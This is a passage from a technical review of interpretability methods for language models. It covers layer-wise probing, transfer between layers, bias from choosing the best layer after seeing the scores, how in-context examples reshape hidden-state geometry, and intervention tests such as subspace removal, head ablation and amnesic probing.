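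Every probe receives the word's embedding, so the method also largely removes the advantage that Hewitt and Liang suspected in layers where words are easy to identify.

Joining two vectors doubles the number of dimensions, which is a serious problem with only 256 prompts. The larger probe may overfit and score below a probe trained on the embeddings alone, even when the layer does add something. Reducing both vectors to a few dozen dimensions first would help. For hypothesis alignment, which has no trained probe, the closest equivalent is a partial correlation that controls for the similarity matrix of the embeddings.

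### Whether two layers use the same directions

Two layers can have equal scores and still store the information differently. A transfer test checks for this by training a probe at one layer and applying it unchanged at another. The results for all pairs of layers form a square table, with the ordinary layer profile on its diagonal. Comparing directions in this way is reasonable within one model because every layer adds its output to the same running vector.

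Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, applied the test to three Greek versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters. In Greek relative clauses, either the subject or the verb can come first without changing the meaning, and the probe had to distinguish the two orders in 128 sentences. Between about layer 5 and layer 19, probes trained at one layer worked on many of the others. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together had an AUC below chance on a run of early layers, where it labelled 99.3 per cent of the verb-first sentences as subject-first. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode the sentences towards the usual subject-first order.

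The 99.3 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe also labelled 98.0 per cent of the subject-first sentences as subject-first. It gave almost every sentence the same label, which could happen just because the features differ in typical size between early and late layers. The AUC is better evidence of a reversal, since it depends only on how the probe ranks the sentences. The probe's weights also changed sign near layer 22. But the probe's only features were four summary statistics of the hidden states (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis). A reversal could mean that verb-first sentences have the higher variance in early layers and the lower variance in late ones, which would be little evidence about directions in the hidden states. A stronger test would use the full vectors and standardise each layer by its own mean and spread before applying the probe.

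In the table-predicting models, Balef and colleagues found that probes trained at an earlier layer worked better on later layers than probes trained at a later layer did on earlier ones. They infer that each layer keeps earlier features and adds new ones, so a probe trained at a later layer may depend on features that earlier layers lack.

Another way to compare directions is to measure angles between the subspaces that two fitted probes use. For a constrained map B with k independent rows, let the columns of Q be k perpendicular unit vectors that span those rows. The singular values of

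Q_iᵀ Q_j

are the cosines of k angles between the subspaces at layers i and j. If one probe uses the first and second of three dimensions and the other uses the first and third, the cosines are 1 and 0. They share one direction and differ completely in the other. Between two random subspaces with k dimensions each in a space of d dimensions, the average squared cosine is k/d. For k = 64 and d = 4,096, that corresponds to a cosine of 0.125 or an angle of 83 degrees, so an average angle of 60 degrees would be a substantial overlap.

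Angles and transfer scores can disagree. If a probe's single direction reverses its sign between two layers, both directions lie on the same line and the angle between those lines is zero, but the transferred probe gets every label wrong. Conversely, if two dimensions always have equal values, one probe may use the first and another the second, so that their directions are perpendicular but their predictions are identical. With fewer prompts than dimensions, the fitted directions also depend heavily on which prompts were in the training set. Researchers should compare any angle between layers with the angle between two probes trained on separate halves of the prompts at one layer. Transfer seems the better main measure, because it compares what the probes predict.

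### Feature profiles of 43 language models

Jalouzot and colleagues compared 43 models by feature importance, fitting the importances separately at every layer. The models have 100 million to 14 billion parameters and come from ten families, of which seven are transformers, two are state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), and one is a recurrent network (RWKV-7).

The correlation between predicted and measured distances was only about 0.2 in the earliest and latest layers but reached 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers. Within a model family, the best fit usually came at a similar relative depth regardless of model size, but this depth differed between families. In many models, the importance of relative clause type and attachment site also peaked in the middle layers. Some of this peak may come from the better overall fit there, because shuffling a feature can't reduce a correlation of 0.2 by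 much.

The same problem affects another finding. For many families, the importances in the last layers were close to those in the first layers. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest that this reflects the need to turn hidden states back into tokens, but the importances would also be close if the features predicted little at either end, because they would all be small. A direct comparison of the layers' similarity matrices did not clearly show the last layers becoming similar to the first again. Dividing each importance by the layer's overall correlation would help to separate the two explanations.

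To compare models with different numbers of layers, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches one profile to match another. For example, it treats a feature with importances of 0, 5, 0 over three layers as identical to one with 0, 0, 5, 5, 0 over five. They then predicted the distances between models from the models' properties. Release date was the most important predictor, followed by family. Parameter count, training data and number of layers mattered less, and architecture type added little.

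The closest match for one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, was in Mamba-790M, a much smaller state-space model. Its most distant match at a similar depth was in Qwen3-4B, a transformer closer to it in size. The evidence on architecture is limited, though, because only three families are not transformers, and all three are newer than GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. Many changes in training data and design also happened together over time, so release date can be used to describe which models are alike but not to explain why.

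### How the best layer depends on task and pooling

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) looked for the best layer in 25 models on 13 datasets. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network at each layer and obtained 617 profiles. The table shows how often the best layer fell in each third of a model.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
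| Classifying single texts | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Classifying pairs of texts | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Rating similarity in meaning | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 34% | 32% |
| Mean pooling | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| Last token | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| BERT's summary token | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Joined vectors of two texts | 23% | 38% | 39% |

Task and pooling overlap in this study, because all 144 profiles with mean pooling come from classifying single texts. Of those, 88 peak in the first third of the layers. Excluding all 144 lowers the share of early peaks for that task from 42 to 23 per cent, so much of the apparent effect of task may be an effect of pooling. A plausible reason is that averaging word vectors already works well for recognising a text's topic or sentiment, whereas a single token can only represent the text after several layers of attention. The breakdowns combine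 both kinds of probe, so they don't show whether a more flexible probe would change which layer performs best.

A peak means little if the profile is nearly flat. Batra and colleagues report that, in models that generate text from left to right, an early layer scored within one point of the best layer in all 24 profiles for multiple-choice questions where the probe read the summary token. These models have no summary token like BERT's. If the probe read the first position instead, the vector there could carry no information from the words that follow, so every layer would be equally uninformative and the profile would be flat.

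The main study tested models with at most 581 million parameters, and it tested its four left-to-right models only on multiple-choice questions. Its results therefore support measuring a full profile for each task and pooling method, but they don't show which layer is best in a current large model.

### Do layers repeat the classical pipeline?

Before neural networks, language software worked in stages, from parts of speech to parsing to meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT follows a similar order. They trained classifiers with access to layers 0 to ℓ, adding one layer at a time, and summarised each task by

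Expected layer = Σ ℓ × gain_ℓ / Σ gain_ℓ

where the sums start at layer 1. Gains of 4, 20, 8, 2 and 0 points over five layers, for example, give an expected layer of 2.2. They also let a classifier learn a weighted mix of all layers and calculated the average depth of the weights. By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

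This study already showed the difference between peak and gain. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the largest gains were mostly in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a classifier can guess from shallow cues. The expected layer therefore depends on how many easy examples a dataset contains, so comparing it between tasks is risky. Tenney and colleagues also found that the order held only on average. In a sentence about someone who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto a city and changed the label to a sports team only after the semantic role had become clear.

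Later work weakened the claim. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that a Dutch and a multilingual BERT add and remove useful information gradually across layers. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original probes and concluded that the separation into stages lacks conclusive support. Using their own probe, which also takes token positions, training rounds and random seeds into account, they found stronger regularities than those related to depth. Kunz and Kuhlmann's results also show that the order of two tasks can depend on the measure and the model.

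Recent work still supports the idea of a rough order. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax before semantics as the emerging consensus for large language models and partly confirms it. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports that psychological properties of words appear in largely the same order in BERT-like and left-to-right models, but are spread differently over the layers. The match between the orders was noisier for words presented without context. An average order like this can exist even when tasks overlap a great deal, and it doesn't show that later layers use the results of earlier ones.

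### Choosing a layer after seeing the scores

Researchers often measure every layer and report the best one. This inflates the score, because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by chance. Suppose 32 layers are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest measured accuracy will be about 4 points too high on average. Errors at different layers are usually correlated, since the layers share test prompts and much of their content. With a correlation of 0.75 between every two layers, the bias falls to about 2 points, which is as large as many published differences.

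Batra and colleagues found that, across 383 cases with BERT-like models, the layer that scored best in hindsight beat the last layer by 3.00 points. Part of this gap would appear even if no layer were truly better, because the layer was picked for its high score. They also tested a formula that selects a layer from the shape of its vectors, without labels. Its choices beat the last layer by 1.20 points. This figure is free of that bias, although they compared variants of the formula on the same 383 cases.

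To avoid inflating the final score, the researcher chooses the layer on data not used for that score. The researcher trains probes on one set of prompts, uses a second set to select the layer, rank and penalty together, and scores only the selected probe on a third. If the hypothesis names a layer or a range of layers in advance, no selection is necessary. If the layer is selected from the data, a permutation test also has to repeat the selection for every shuffle.

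If there are too few prompts for three sets, the researcher can use nested cross-validation instead of a fixed split. The researcher divides the prompts into five groups, holds out one, chooses the layer by cross-validation within the other four, and scores that choice on the held-out group, then repeats this for each of the other groups. The five rounds may select different layers, and how much they vary indicates how well the data determine the peak. If they select layers 3, 4, 4, 3 and 4, the researcher can place the peak at layer 3 or 4 but has no good basis for choosing between them.

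## Measuring how a task representation changes when examples are added

Adding a few solved examples to a prompt often improves a model's answers. The weights stay the same, so the improvement must come from different activations. A researcher can measure how well the hidden states fit a hypothesis with and without examples, and check whether the fit improves along with the answers. The main difficulty is that examples also make the prompt longer and add new words and numbers, which change the hidden states whether or not the model learns anything from the examples.

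Yousefi and colleagues made this comparison in the study of lines and activities discussed in earlier sections. The first version, *In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (2023), has three tasks. The 2024 revision, *Decoding In-Context Learning*, keeps two of them and reports results at five layers. Both versions use Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B, 2023 models that are far weaker than current ones, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to how today's models behave.

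### The line task

Each of the 256 prompts lists two to eight points on a line and ends with only the x value of another point. This last x is within the range of the listed x values in half of the prompts and above that range in the other half. The model's error is the absolute difference between the y it predicts and the true y.

Both models made smaller errors when given more points, except that Vicuna did not improve at values of x beyond the listed range. At the last layer, logistic regression recovered the slope more accurately as the number of points grew. Alignment with the slope hypothesis also rose, but a classifier for the line's intercept improved only slightly. The models' answers tended to have smaller errors when the slope classifier was more accurate.

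The revised version shows that adding points raised alignment at some layers but not at the first. With more points, the line's slope also became easier to read from Vicuna, but this didn't help the model extend the line beyond them.

### The reading task

Ten names and ten activities give 100 simple statements, such as "Natalie is playing basketball". The prompts about Patricia, Joseph and Oliver come from this task, and each contains one to three of these statements. Yousefi and colleagues compared prompts without examples with prompts that began with one solved example. In the sample prompts they print, the example's answer is a different activity from the one in question.

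The example improved both models' answers when the prompt contained two or three statements. Llama-2 already answered perfectly without the example when there was only one statement. A classifier also recovered the correct activity more accurately from the longer prompts when they included the example. With a single statement, the example made classification harder because it introduced a second activity.

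In the revised version's analysis, alignment with the matrix that combines name and activity rose significantly at only one Llama-2 layer. This is weak support for the idea that examples generally bring the hidden states closer to the task's structure.

They also measured attention in the last layer. For each prompt, they divided the answer's average attention to the relevant statement by its average attention to a distracting one. The ratio rose significantly in Vicuna. It also rose in Llama-2, but not significantly, even though that model's answers improved significantly.

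### Alignment in the persona prompts

The third task, which appears only in the 2023 version, tested resistance to misleading instructions. Each prompt contained a list of what ten people were doing and a question about one of them. Some prompts began by assigning the model the role of Hannah, who is always factual, and others also included the statement that Hannah always answers incorrectly. Adding a solved example improved accuracy, with the largest gain on the deceptive prompts. The table gives the alignments at the last layer.

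| Model and prompt | Activity, no example | Activity, one example | Name, no example | Name, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain | 0.022 | 0.138 | 0.060 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2, truthful | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.043 | 0.558 |
| Llama-2, deceptive | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.342 |
| Vicuna, plain | 0.053 | 0.190 | 0.040 | 0.073 |
| Vicuna, truthful | 0.042 | 0.177 | 0.039 | 0.558 |
| Vicuna, deceptive | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.176 |

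Yousefi and colleagues suggest that examples protect the models by making the hidden states more similar for prompts that share relevant information. But the question includes the name and asks for the activity, and on the deceptive prompts, alignment with the activity fell in Llama-2 and stayed the same in Vicuna, even though the answers improved. Whatever improved the answers did not bring prompts with the same answer closer together overall. The two values of 0.558 are identical to four decimal places in the original, which may be a copying error.

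### What the significance tests support

The test in the 2023 version seems to have counted every pair of prompts twice and included the diagonal of the similarity matrix. That version reports a p-value of 0.0881 for a correlation of 0.0171, which implies about 10,000 observations. This matches the 100 × 100 entries in the full matrix, but 100 prompts form only 4,950 distinct pairs. With 4,950 observations, the p-value would be 0.23, even without accounting for the dependence between pairs that share a prompt.

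The diagonal causes a larger problem. Suppose the prompts cross ten names with ten activities, and the model's similarities are unrelated to either. The diagonal entries are still the highest in both matrices, which alone produces a rank correlation of 0.052. The reported alignments without an example are about that size, averaging 0.047 for the activity and 0.052 for the name. If the 10,000 entries are treated as independent, a correlation of 0.052 has a p-value below 0.0001. Most of the "significant" alignments without an example are therefore probably artifacts of the diagonal, although it can't explain the jumps to 0.558 and 0.342.

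The revised version uses Fisher's z test and gives the significance threshold as 0.01 in the text and 0.05 in a figure caption. The standard form of this test for comparing two correlations assumes separate samples, but the prompts with and without examples contain the same questions. Recomputing the correlations on random subsets of the lines or questions would give a better margin of error.

Yousefi and colleagues write that they "demonstrate the behavioral effect of improved task representations", but their evidence is correlational. They never change the hidden states to see whether the answers change. The correlation in the line task is especially hard to interpret because accuracy and slope information both rise with the number of points, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

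### More points also mean more input

Two points determine a line, so a prompt with eight points contains no more information about the slope than a prompt with two. But the extra points can make the slope much easier to guess without working out which y belongs to which x. Suppose the x values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the slope is either 10 or 20. A simple rule is to guess 20 if the gap between the largest and smallest y is large, and 10 otherwise. Two points cover a third of the x range on average, and eight points cover seven ninths. With the best threshold for each case, the rule is right 67 per cent of the time with two points and 98 per cent with eight.

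A probe on pooled hidden states could use a similar cue. Its accuracy would then rise with every added point even if the model never computed the slope. The lack of any gain at the first layer is some evidence against this explanation, because the hidden states there are still close to the input. But it rules out only the simplest version, since later layers may turn the tokens of a number into a magnitude, which would make the spread of the y values easier for the probe to decode even if the model did not represent the line.

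Several controls would separate the two explanations:

| Change to the eight-point prompt | What it keeps | What a similar rise in score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the y values among the points | All the numbers and the length | The probe reads the spread of the numbers, not the line. |
| Repeat two points four times each | The length and the slope | Length or repetition is enough. |
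| Probe the input embeddings only | All the text | The layers contribute little to the rise. |
| Use only the last token, with the same final x in every prompt | The points and the slope | The model has carried information from the points to the place where it answers. |

Shuffling is probably the most informative of these controls. The rule based on the gap in y would still predict the original slope correctly 98 per cent of the time, even though the shuffled points no longer fall on a line. If alignment with the original slope rose as much for shuffled points as for real ones, the rise would not show whether the model represents lines.

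Testing the link to behaviour requires keeping the number of points constant. Yousefi and colleagues already had suitable material, because they also tested up to five orders of the same points. The order affected both models' errors, especially Llama-2's, and an order that suited one model often did not suit the other. Reordering changes neither the numbers nor the line, so a researcher could check whether the slope is harder to read in the orders that lead to larger errors. A link found this way would be much more convincing than one between averages for different numbers of points.

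This confound affects the reading task less because the example in that task has a different answer, so the added text does not help a probe guess the correct activity.

### The same amount of text with different labels

In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) varied how difficult the examples were to learn from while keeping their number the same. They divided sentences from a dataset of moral judgements into two classes according to the model's own hidden states. For a direction w, a sentence with hidden state h belongs to class 1 if wᵀh is positive and to class 0 otherwise. The prompt lists sentences with these labels, and the model has to label a new one.

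Xiong and colleagues used eight directions. Seven were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them (numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512). The eighth came from a logistic regression on the dataset's original labels. They repeated this at five layers in each of eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. This gave 40 classification tasks per model, with 200 trials for each task.

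The models learned labels based on the original judgements or the first eight components far better than labels based on later components. In the tasks they learned well, capacity and the signal-to-noise ratio at the last layer rose as examples were added, while the spread within each class and the number of dimensions it occupied fell. Capacity reflects how easily a flat boundary separates the classes. For components 32, 128 and 512, these changes were small or absent even after hundreds of examples.

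Prompt length alone can't explain the changes, because prompts for the difficult labels contained just as many examples. The line study lacks this kind of comparison. The comparison also limits the claim that examples improve task representations, since the improvement depended on whether the labels followed a direction that was already prominent. Slopes and activities could well be prominent already, so the two studies are compatible.

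Accuracy correlated with capacity at 0.83, with the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.71, with spread at −0.78 and with dimension at −0.87. These correlations combine easy and difficult labels, few and many examples, and different models, so they have the same weakness as the correlation in the line study. They also use the last layer, which feeds directly into the output, so a model that labels most sentences correctly must already have separated them there to some extent. A correlation with an earlier layer would be more informative.

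Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules applied to the same hidden states. The models' answers best matched a rule that averages the vectors of each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average. Some of the other rules got more labels right, so the models did not make full use of the information in their last layer.

### How examples affect different layers

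*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025; titled *From Compression to Expression* in the ICLR 2026 version) studied how examples separate one task from another at each layer. In one set of tasks, which uses letters, the model should continue "c →" with d after examples such as a → b and b → c, but with C after a → A and b → B. Each of the five letter tasks had 100 prompts, normally with 15 examples per prompt. The query was always the same, and the vector came from the last token.

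For each task t, they calculated the mean vector m_t and the average squared distance v_t of the prompts from that mean. They then combined these for all pairs of tasks:

TDNV = Σ (v_t + v_u) / (2‖m_t − m_u‖²), summed over all ordered pairs of different tasks t and u

Task-distance normalised variance (TDNV) is low when prompts for the same task lie close together and different tasks lie far apart. If two tasks both have a variance of 4 and their means are 4 apart, each order of the pair contributes 8/32, so the TDNV is 0.5. TDNV tests the same idea as a hypothesis matrix with 1 for pairs of prompts from the same task and 0 for all other pairs.

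In all the model families the paper tested, including the state-space model Mamba, TDNV fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. The paper interprets the fall as the model extracting the task from the examples, and the rise as the model applying it to the query. The explanation for the rise doesn't fully fit the letter tasks. With a fixed query, every prompt for a task has the same answer, so differences between queries can't cause the vectors to spread out again.

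Two controls support the first half. A model with random weights had a flat profile, and the dip appeared only as training progressed. Wrong labels in the examples also made the tasks less distinct and reduced accuracy, and errors in later examples did more damage than errors in earlier ones. A wrong label barely changes the prompt's length, so the effect depends on the relation between inputs and labels and not just on the amount of text.

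Performance and compactness both improved with more examples, in agreement with Yousefi and colleagues. But averaging alone could produce much of the gain in compactness. If the last token held the average of K independent example vectors, going from two examples to eight would cut the variance within each task to a quarter. The task means would not change, so TDNV would also fall to a quarter. Jiang and colleagues include this effect in their theory, in which attention reduces both the variance and the bias of the task vector. A fall in TDNV therefore shows that the task has become easier to identify, but not that the model represents it in a new way.

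Their layer profile also suggests that the last layer, where the 2023 line study measured slopes, is a poor place to look for task representations, because prompts for the same task have spread apart again by then. The revised line study found no gain at the first layer, which fits this profile because the model has done little to combine the points by that stage.

This profile may not hold for every kind of context. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) examined whether the path of hidden states from token to token straightens as the context grows. In Gemma-2 models, the path consistently straightened for ordinary text and structured grid tasks, but not for few-shot tasks and question answering.

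### Learning from examples and learning by fine-tuning

A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which changes its weights. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with the same examples in the same order. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, and a straight line in the plane divided the pairs into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". The main experiments used Llama3-8B and up to 200 examples per class.

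Fine-tuning and adding examples to the prompt led to similar accuracy across all 10,000 possible inputs, but the similarity matrices differed sharply. After fine-tuning, the hidden states in the middle layers pointed in two nearly opposite directions, one for each class. With examples in the prompt, the hidden states stayed varied and specific to the input at every layer. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-8B.

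Alignment with a label matrix would therefore be high after fine-tuning and much lower with examples in the prompt, even though the model classifies about equally well in both cases. This qualifies the expectation behind the line study that better answers come with closer grouping. It does not contradict the study's result, because a slope describes the whole task, while a "Baz" label describes one input within a task. It is also consistent with the finding by Xiong and colleagues that examples make classes easier to separate, because classes can be separable without forming clusters.

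Confavreux and colleagues also found that when an input had already appeared among the examples, its hidden state resembled those of other inputs from the examples, whatever their class. These hidden states were more similar to each other than those of new inputs from the same class, with both 10 and 200 examples per class. A researcher who mixes seen and new inputs will therefore find groups unrelated to the labels. The simplest solution is to test only inputs that are absent from the prompt.

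The order of the examples also matters. When the labels strictly alternated, the model continued the pattern and gave every query the same label, even for inputs that the prompt had just labelled differently. Random orders avoid this problem. Confavreux and colleagues describe their evidence linking the representations to differences in learning as correlational and recommend interventions as the next step.

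### Following two hypotheses at once

Most of these comparisons follow a single hypothesis. In their experiment with coloured shapes, Zhao and colleagues followed two hypotheses throughout training, over 10,000 passes through the data. Alignment with shared attributes peaked early, coming close to 1 in some models, and measurements at only the beginning and end would have missed that peak.

The early peak also appeared in two further artificial languages. One has simple sentences in which the classes of the subject and verb together determine the class of the object. In the other, nested brackets determine which earlier word controls the last one. The later shift towards labels was less complete in this second language, and the narrowest models, with hidden states of 8 or 16 numbers, kept much of the attribute structure to the end.

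A simplified model without attention explains why shared attributes come first. It represents an input as the sum of a vector for its identifier and vectors for its attributes. In the first step of training, each input's vector moves in response to the labels of all the inputs that share something with it. With five inputs per label, and ignoring a centring step, its own label gets a weight of 11, labels that share one attribute get 5, and labels that share none get 0. The first step therefore already follows the attribute matrix. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the model scales every vector to length 1 and training reaches the best possible solution, only the labels determine the final arrangement.

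These changes come from updates to the weights, so they don't show that examples in a prompt would produce the same sequence. They do agree with the fine-tuning results of Confavreux and colleagues, where changing the weights also made vectors cluster by label. Alignment with labels was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could retain the attribute structure, so a study of the last layer alone would overstate the role of the labels.

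The line task could use the same design. One matrix would group prompts by slope, and a rival would treat prompts as similar if their answers are close. The two matrices can differ because lines with different slopes can pass through the same point, and one line gives different answers for different values of x. Measuring both alignments at every layer, for each number of points from two to eight, would show whether the model groups prompts first by slope and then by answer. The shuffled points would show how much of the change in each alignment comes from the numbers alone.

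## Checking that the model uses the structure the probe found

A model's hidden states can be arranged exactly as a hypothesis predicts even if the model does not use that arrangement. In the last layer, for example, prompts with the same answer may lie close together because the model has already computed the same next word for all of them, so the grouping plays no part in producing the answer. Earlier layers can also contain by-products, in directions that no later layer uses.

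A probe can find structure that the model doesn't use. Correlations between a representation and behaviour, like those in the study of lines by Yousefi and colleagues, can't rule this out. The researcher has to change the hidden states during a run and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

### Planning an intervention

The researcher first predicts what the model will output after its hidden states are changed. In the slope task, the points (0.44, 13.8) and (0.86, 22.2) lie on the line y = 20x + 5, so the correct answer at x = 0.49 is 14.8. Suppose the researcher changes the hidden states so that the probe decodes a slope of 10. If the model computes its answer from the slope and the intercept, it should now answer 9.9. If it starts from the nearest listed point and uses the slope only for the remaining distance, it should answer 14.3. An answer of 9.9 would be hard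 to explain as general damage to the model.

Let the k rows of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions as the rows of the fitted map B. Removing the subspace means replacing each hidden state h with

h′ = h − QᵀQ(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average hidden state, so every prompt gets the average value in those directions. Moving a prompt within the subspace means using

h′ = h + QᵀQ(t − h)

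where t is a hidden state with the desired value. In the earlier example with two slopes and two wordings, the second number held the slope. Removing it turns P1 from (5, 1) into (5, 0), and moving P1 to a slope of 10 gives (5, −1), which is the vector of P3.

Removing a subspace tests only whether the answers get worse, and many kinds of damage would make them worse. The test therefore needs a control that removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, but matching the dimensions alone is not enough. A random subspace with 3 of 4,096 dimensions contains 0.07 per cent of the variance on average, while a fitted one may contain far more, so removing the fitted one can change the hidden states more. In Gokul and Meher's study, deleting the directions of highest variance did far more damage than deleting the same number of the probe's directions. A fair control moves each hidden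 state by the same distance as the real intervention.

The researcher should also run the altered model on tasks that the intervention should not affect if the hypothesis is true, such as continuing ordinary text. If performance falls on those tasks too, the intervention has probably just damaged the model.

A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because later layers may rebuild the missing information from other tokens or from a second copy elsewhere in the hidden states. Intervening at every layer, on all the tokens that hold the information, makes this less likely.

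### A map of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk over the grid, in which each word neighbours the one before, and measured the total probability the model gave to valid next words. They also averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the first two principal components of these averages. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. Rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results.

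To measure the match, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours lie close together. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

In a preliminary intervention, they replaced the last word's principal components with those of another word and checked whether the model's top prediction was now a neighbour of that other word. The table gives the percentage of successes.

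| Graph | No change | Random vector | Two components moved | Three components moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 20 | 17 | 61 | 77 |
| Square grid | 17 | 16 | 57 | 68 |
| Hexagonal grid | 7 | 6 | 30 | 42 |

Park and colleagues concluded that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions. The components could have that role even if the model doesn't use the map. They also help to identify the word, so changing them may make the hidden state resemble the other word's. A model that has only stored which words followed which would then also predict the other word's neighbours.

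### Geometry from copying

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that such a memory is enough. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, the units that make up an attention module. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve the word that followed. In a random walk, that word is always a valid neighbour. Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not follow the curve expected if the model succeeded once a word had appeared once or twice. But their calculation covered only that simple rule, and a real circuit could become reliable more gradually.

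The previous-token heads may also produce the map. Each word's hidden state receives some information from the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector becomes its own vector plus a mixture of its neighbours':

ẽ_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of i

Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and their principal components showed a clear grid. The effect can be checked by hand with six words on a ring, whose vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. After one step of mixing, neighbours have a cosine of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17 and opposite words 0. Alignment with a hypothesis matrix that has a 1 for neighbours is then 0.98, even though the calculation only adds vectors.

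Arditi also switched off some of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Map |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear grid |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Clear grid |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Ablating the induction heads removes most of the accuracy but leaves the map in place, so the map alone can't produce good predictions. Showing that the map is unnecessary would require an ablation that removes the map but preserves accuracy. None of these ablations did that, because the previous-token heads contribute to both the map and the accuracy.

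Mixing alone also does not explain the timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Arditi acknowledges this and also acknowledges that real heads transform the information they copy instead of simply adding it.

### Removing the map

In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) reports removing the map directly. Ransome combined the top two components from ten runs with the same words in the same places into a three-dimensional subspace. Over ten prompts of 1,500 tokens, the model normally gave valid neighbours 89.4 per cent of the probability. Removing the subspace lowered this to 69.5 per cent, while removing a random subspace left it almost unchanged at 89.7 per cent.

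Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads left 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well left 20 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the predictions.

The 20-point drop shows that something in the subspace matters, but not that the map does. Removing the directions in which the word averages differ most also makes the words harder to tell apart, which would impair an induction circuit. The random subspace is a weak control because it probably contained very little of the variance. A more specific test would shuffle the 16 words' positions within the subspace, applying the same shuffle wherever a word occurs. This would destroy the grid but keep the words distinct, so copying should mostly survive.

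Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and an inferred structure work side by side. They replaced the last word's hidden state in a prompt about a ring with the one from a prompt about a grid that ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost fully transferred the preference for the grid's neighbours. This result is less informative than it looks, because the last hidden state after the final layer determines the next word. Replacing it there must transfer the prediction, however the model arrived at it.

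Their other intervention is more useful. They added the average difference between grid and ring hidden states to new ring prompts, which produced 45 per cent of the full shift towards the grid's neighbours. A random vector of the same length and a difference calculated after shuffling the grid and ring labels both had almost no effect. This suggests that the model represents which kind of graph it is reading and that this affects its predictions. It doesn't show that the model uses each word's position on the map. Their evidence about the map itself is mixed, because the normalised energy of the ring, which should fall as the map forms, went from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 ± 0.076 with a long one.

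### Erasing a property until no probe can find it

Removing one fitted subspace often leaves some of the property behind. Suppose two numbers each encode the activity, with averages of (1, 1) for reading and (−1, −1) for swimming. If the first number is less noisy, a classifier may give it twice the weight of the second. Removing the classifier's direction leaves averages of (−0.2, 0.4) for reading and (0.2, −0.4) for swimming, so a new classifier can still distinguish the activities.

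Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper, deals with this by repeating the removal. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its directions, trains another on what remains, and continues until new probes fail. If the model's behaviour then changes more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the model probably used the property. Later linear erasure methods try to choose all the directions at once. In the example, removing the direction between the two averages makes them equal, so a least-squares classifier can no longer tell the two classes apart. None of these methods is guaranteed to remove information that only a non-linear probe can read.

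*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) applied repeated erasure to a version of the word task that can't be solved just by remembering successors. The model reads a random walk over fruit names and a few example pairs, such as "lime" to "fig", where the second fruit is two steps to the right of the first. It then has to find the fruit two steps to the right of a new one. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) had confirmed that a map forms as the walk gets longer, but models still largely failed at this task.

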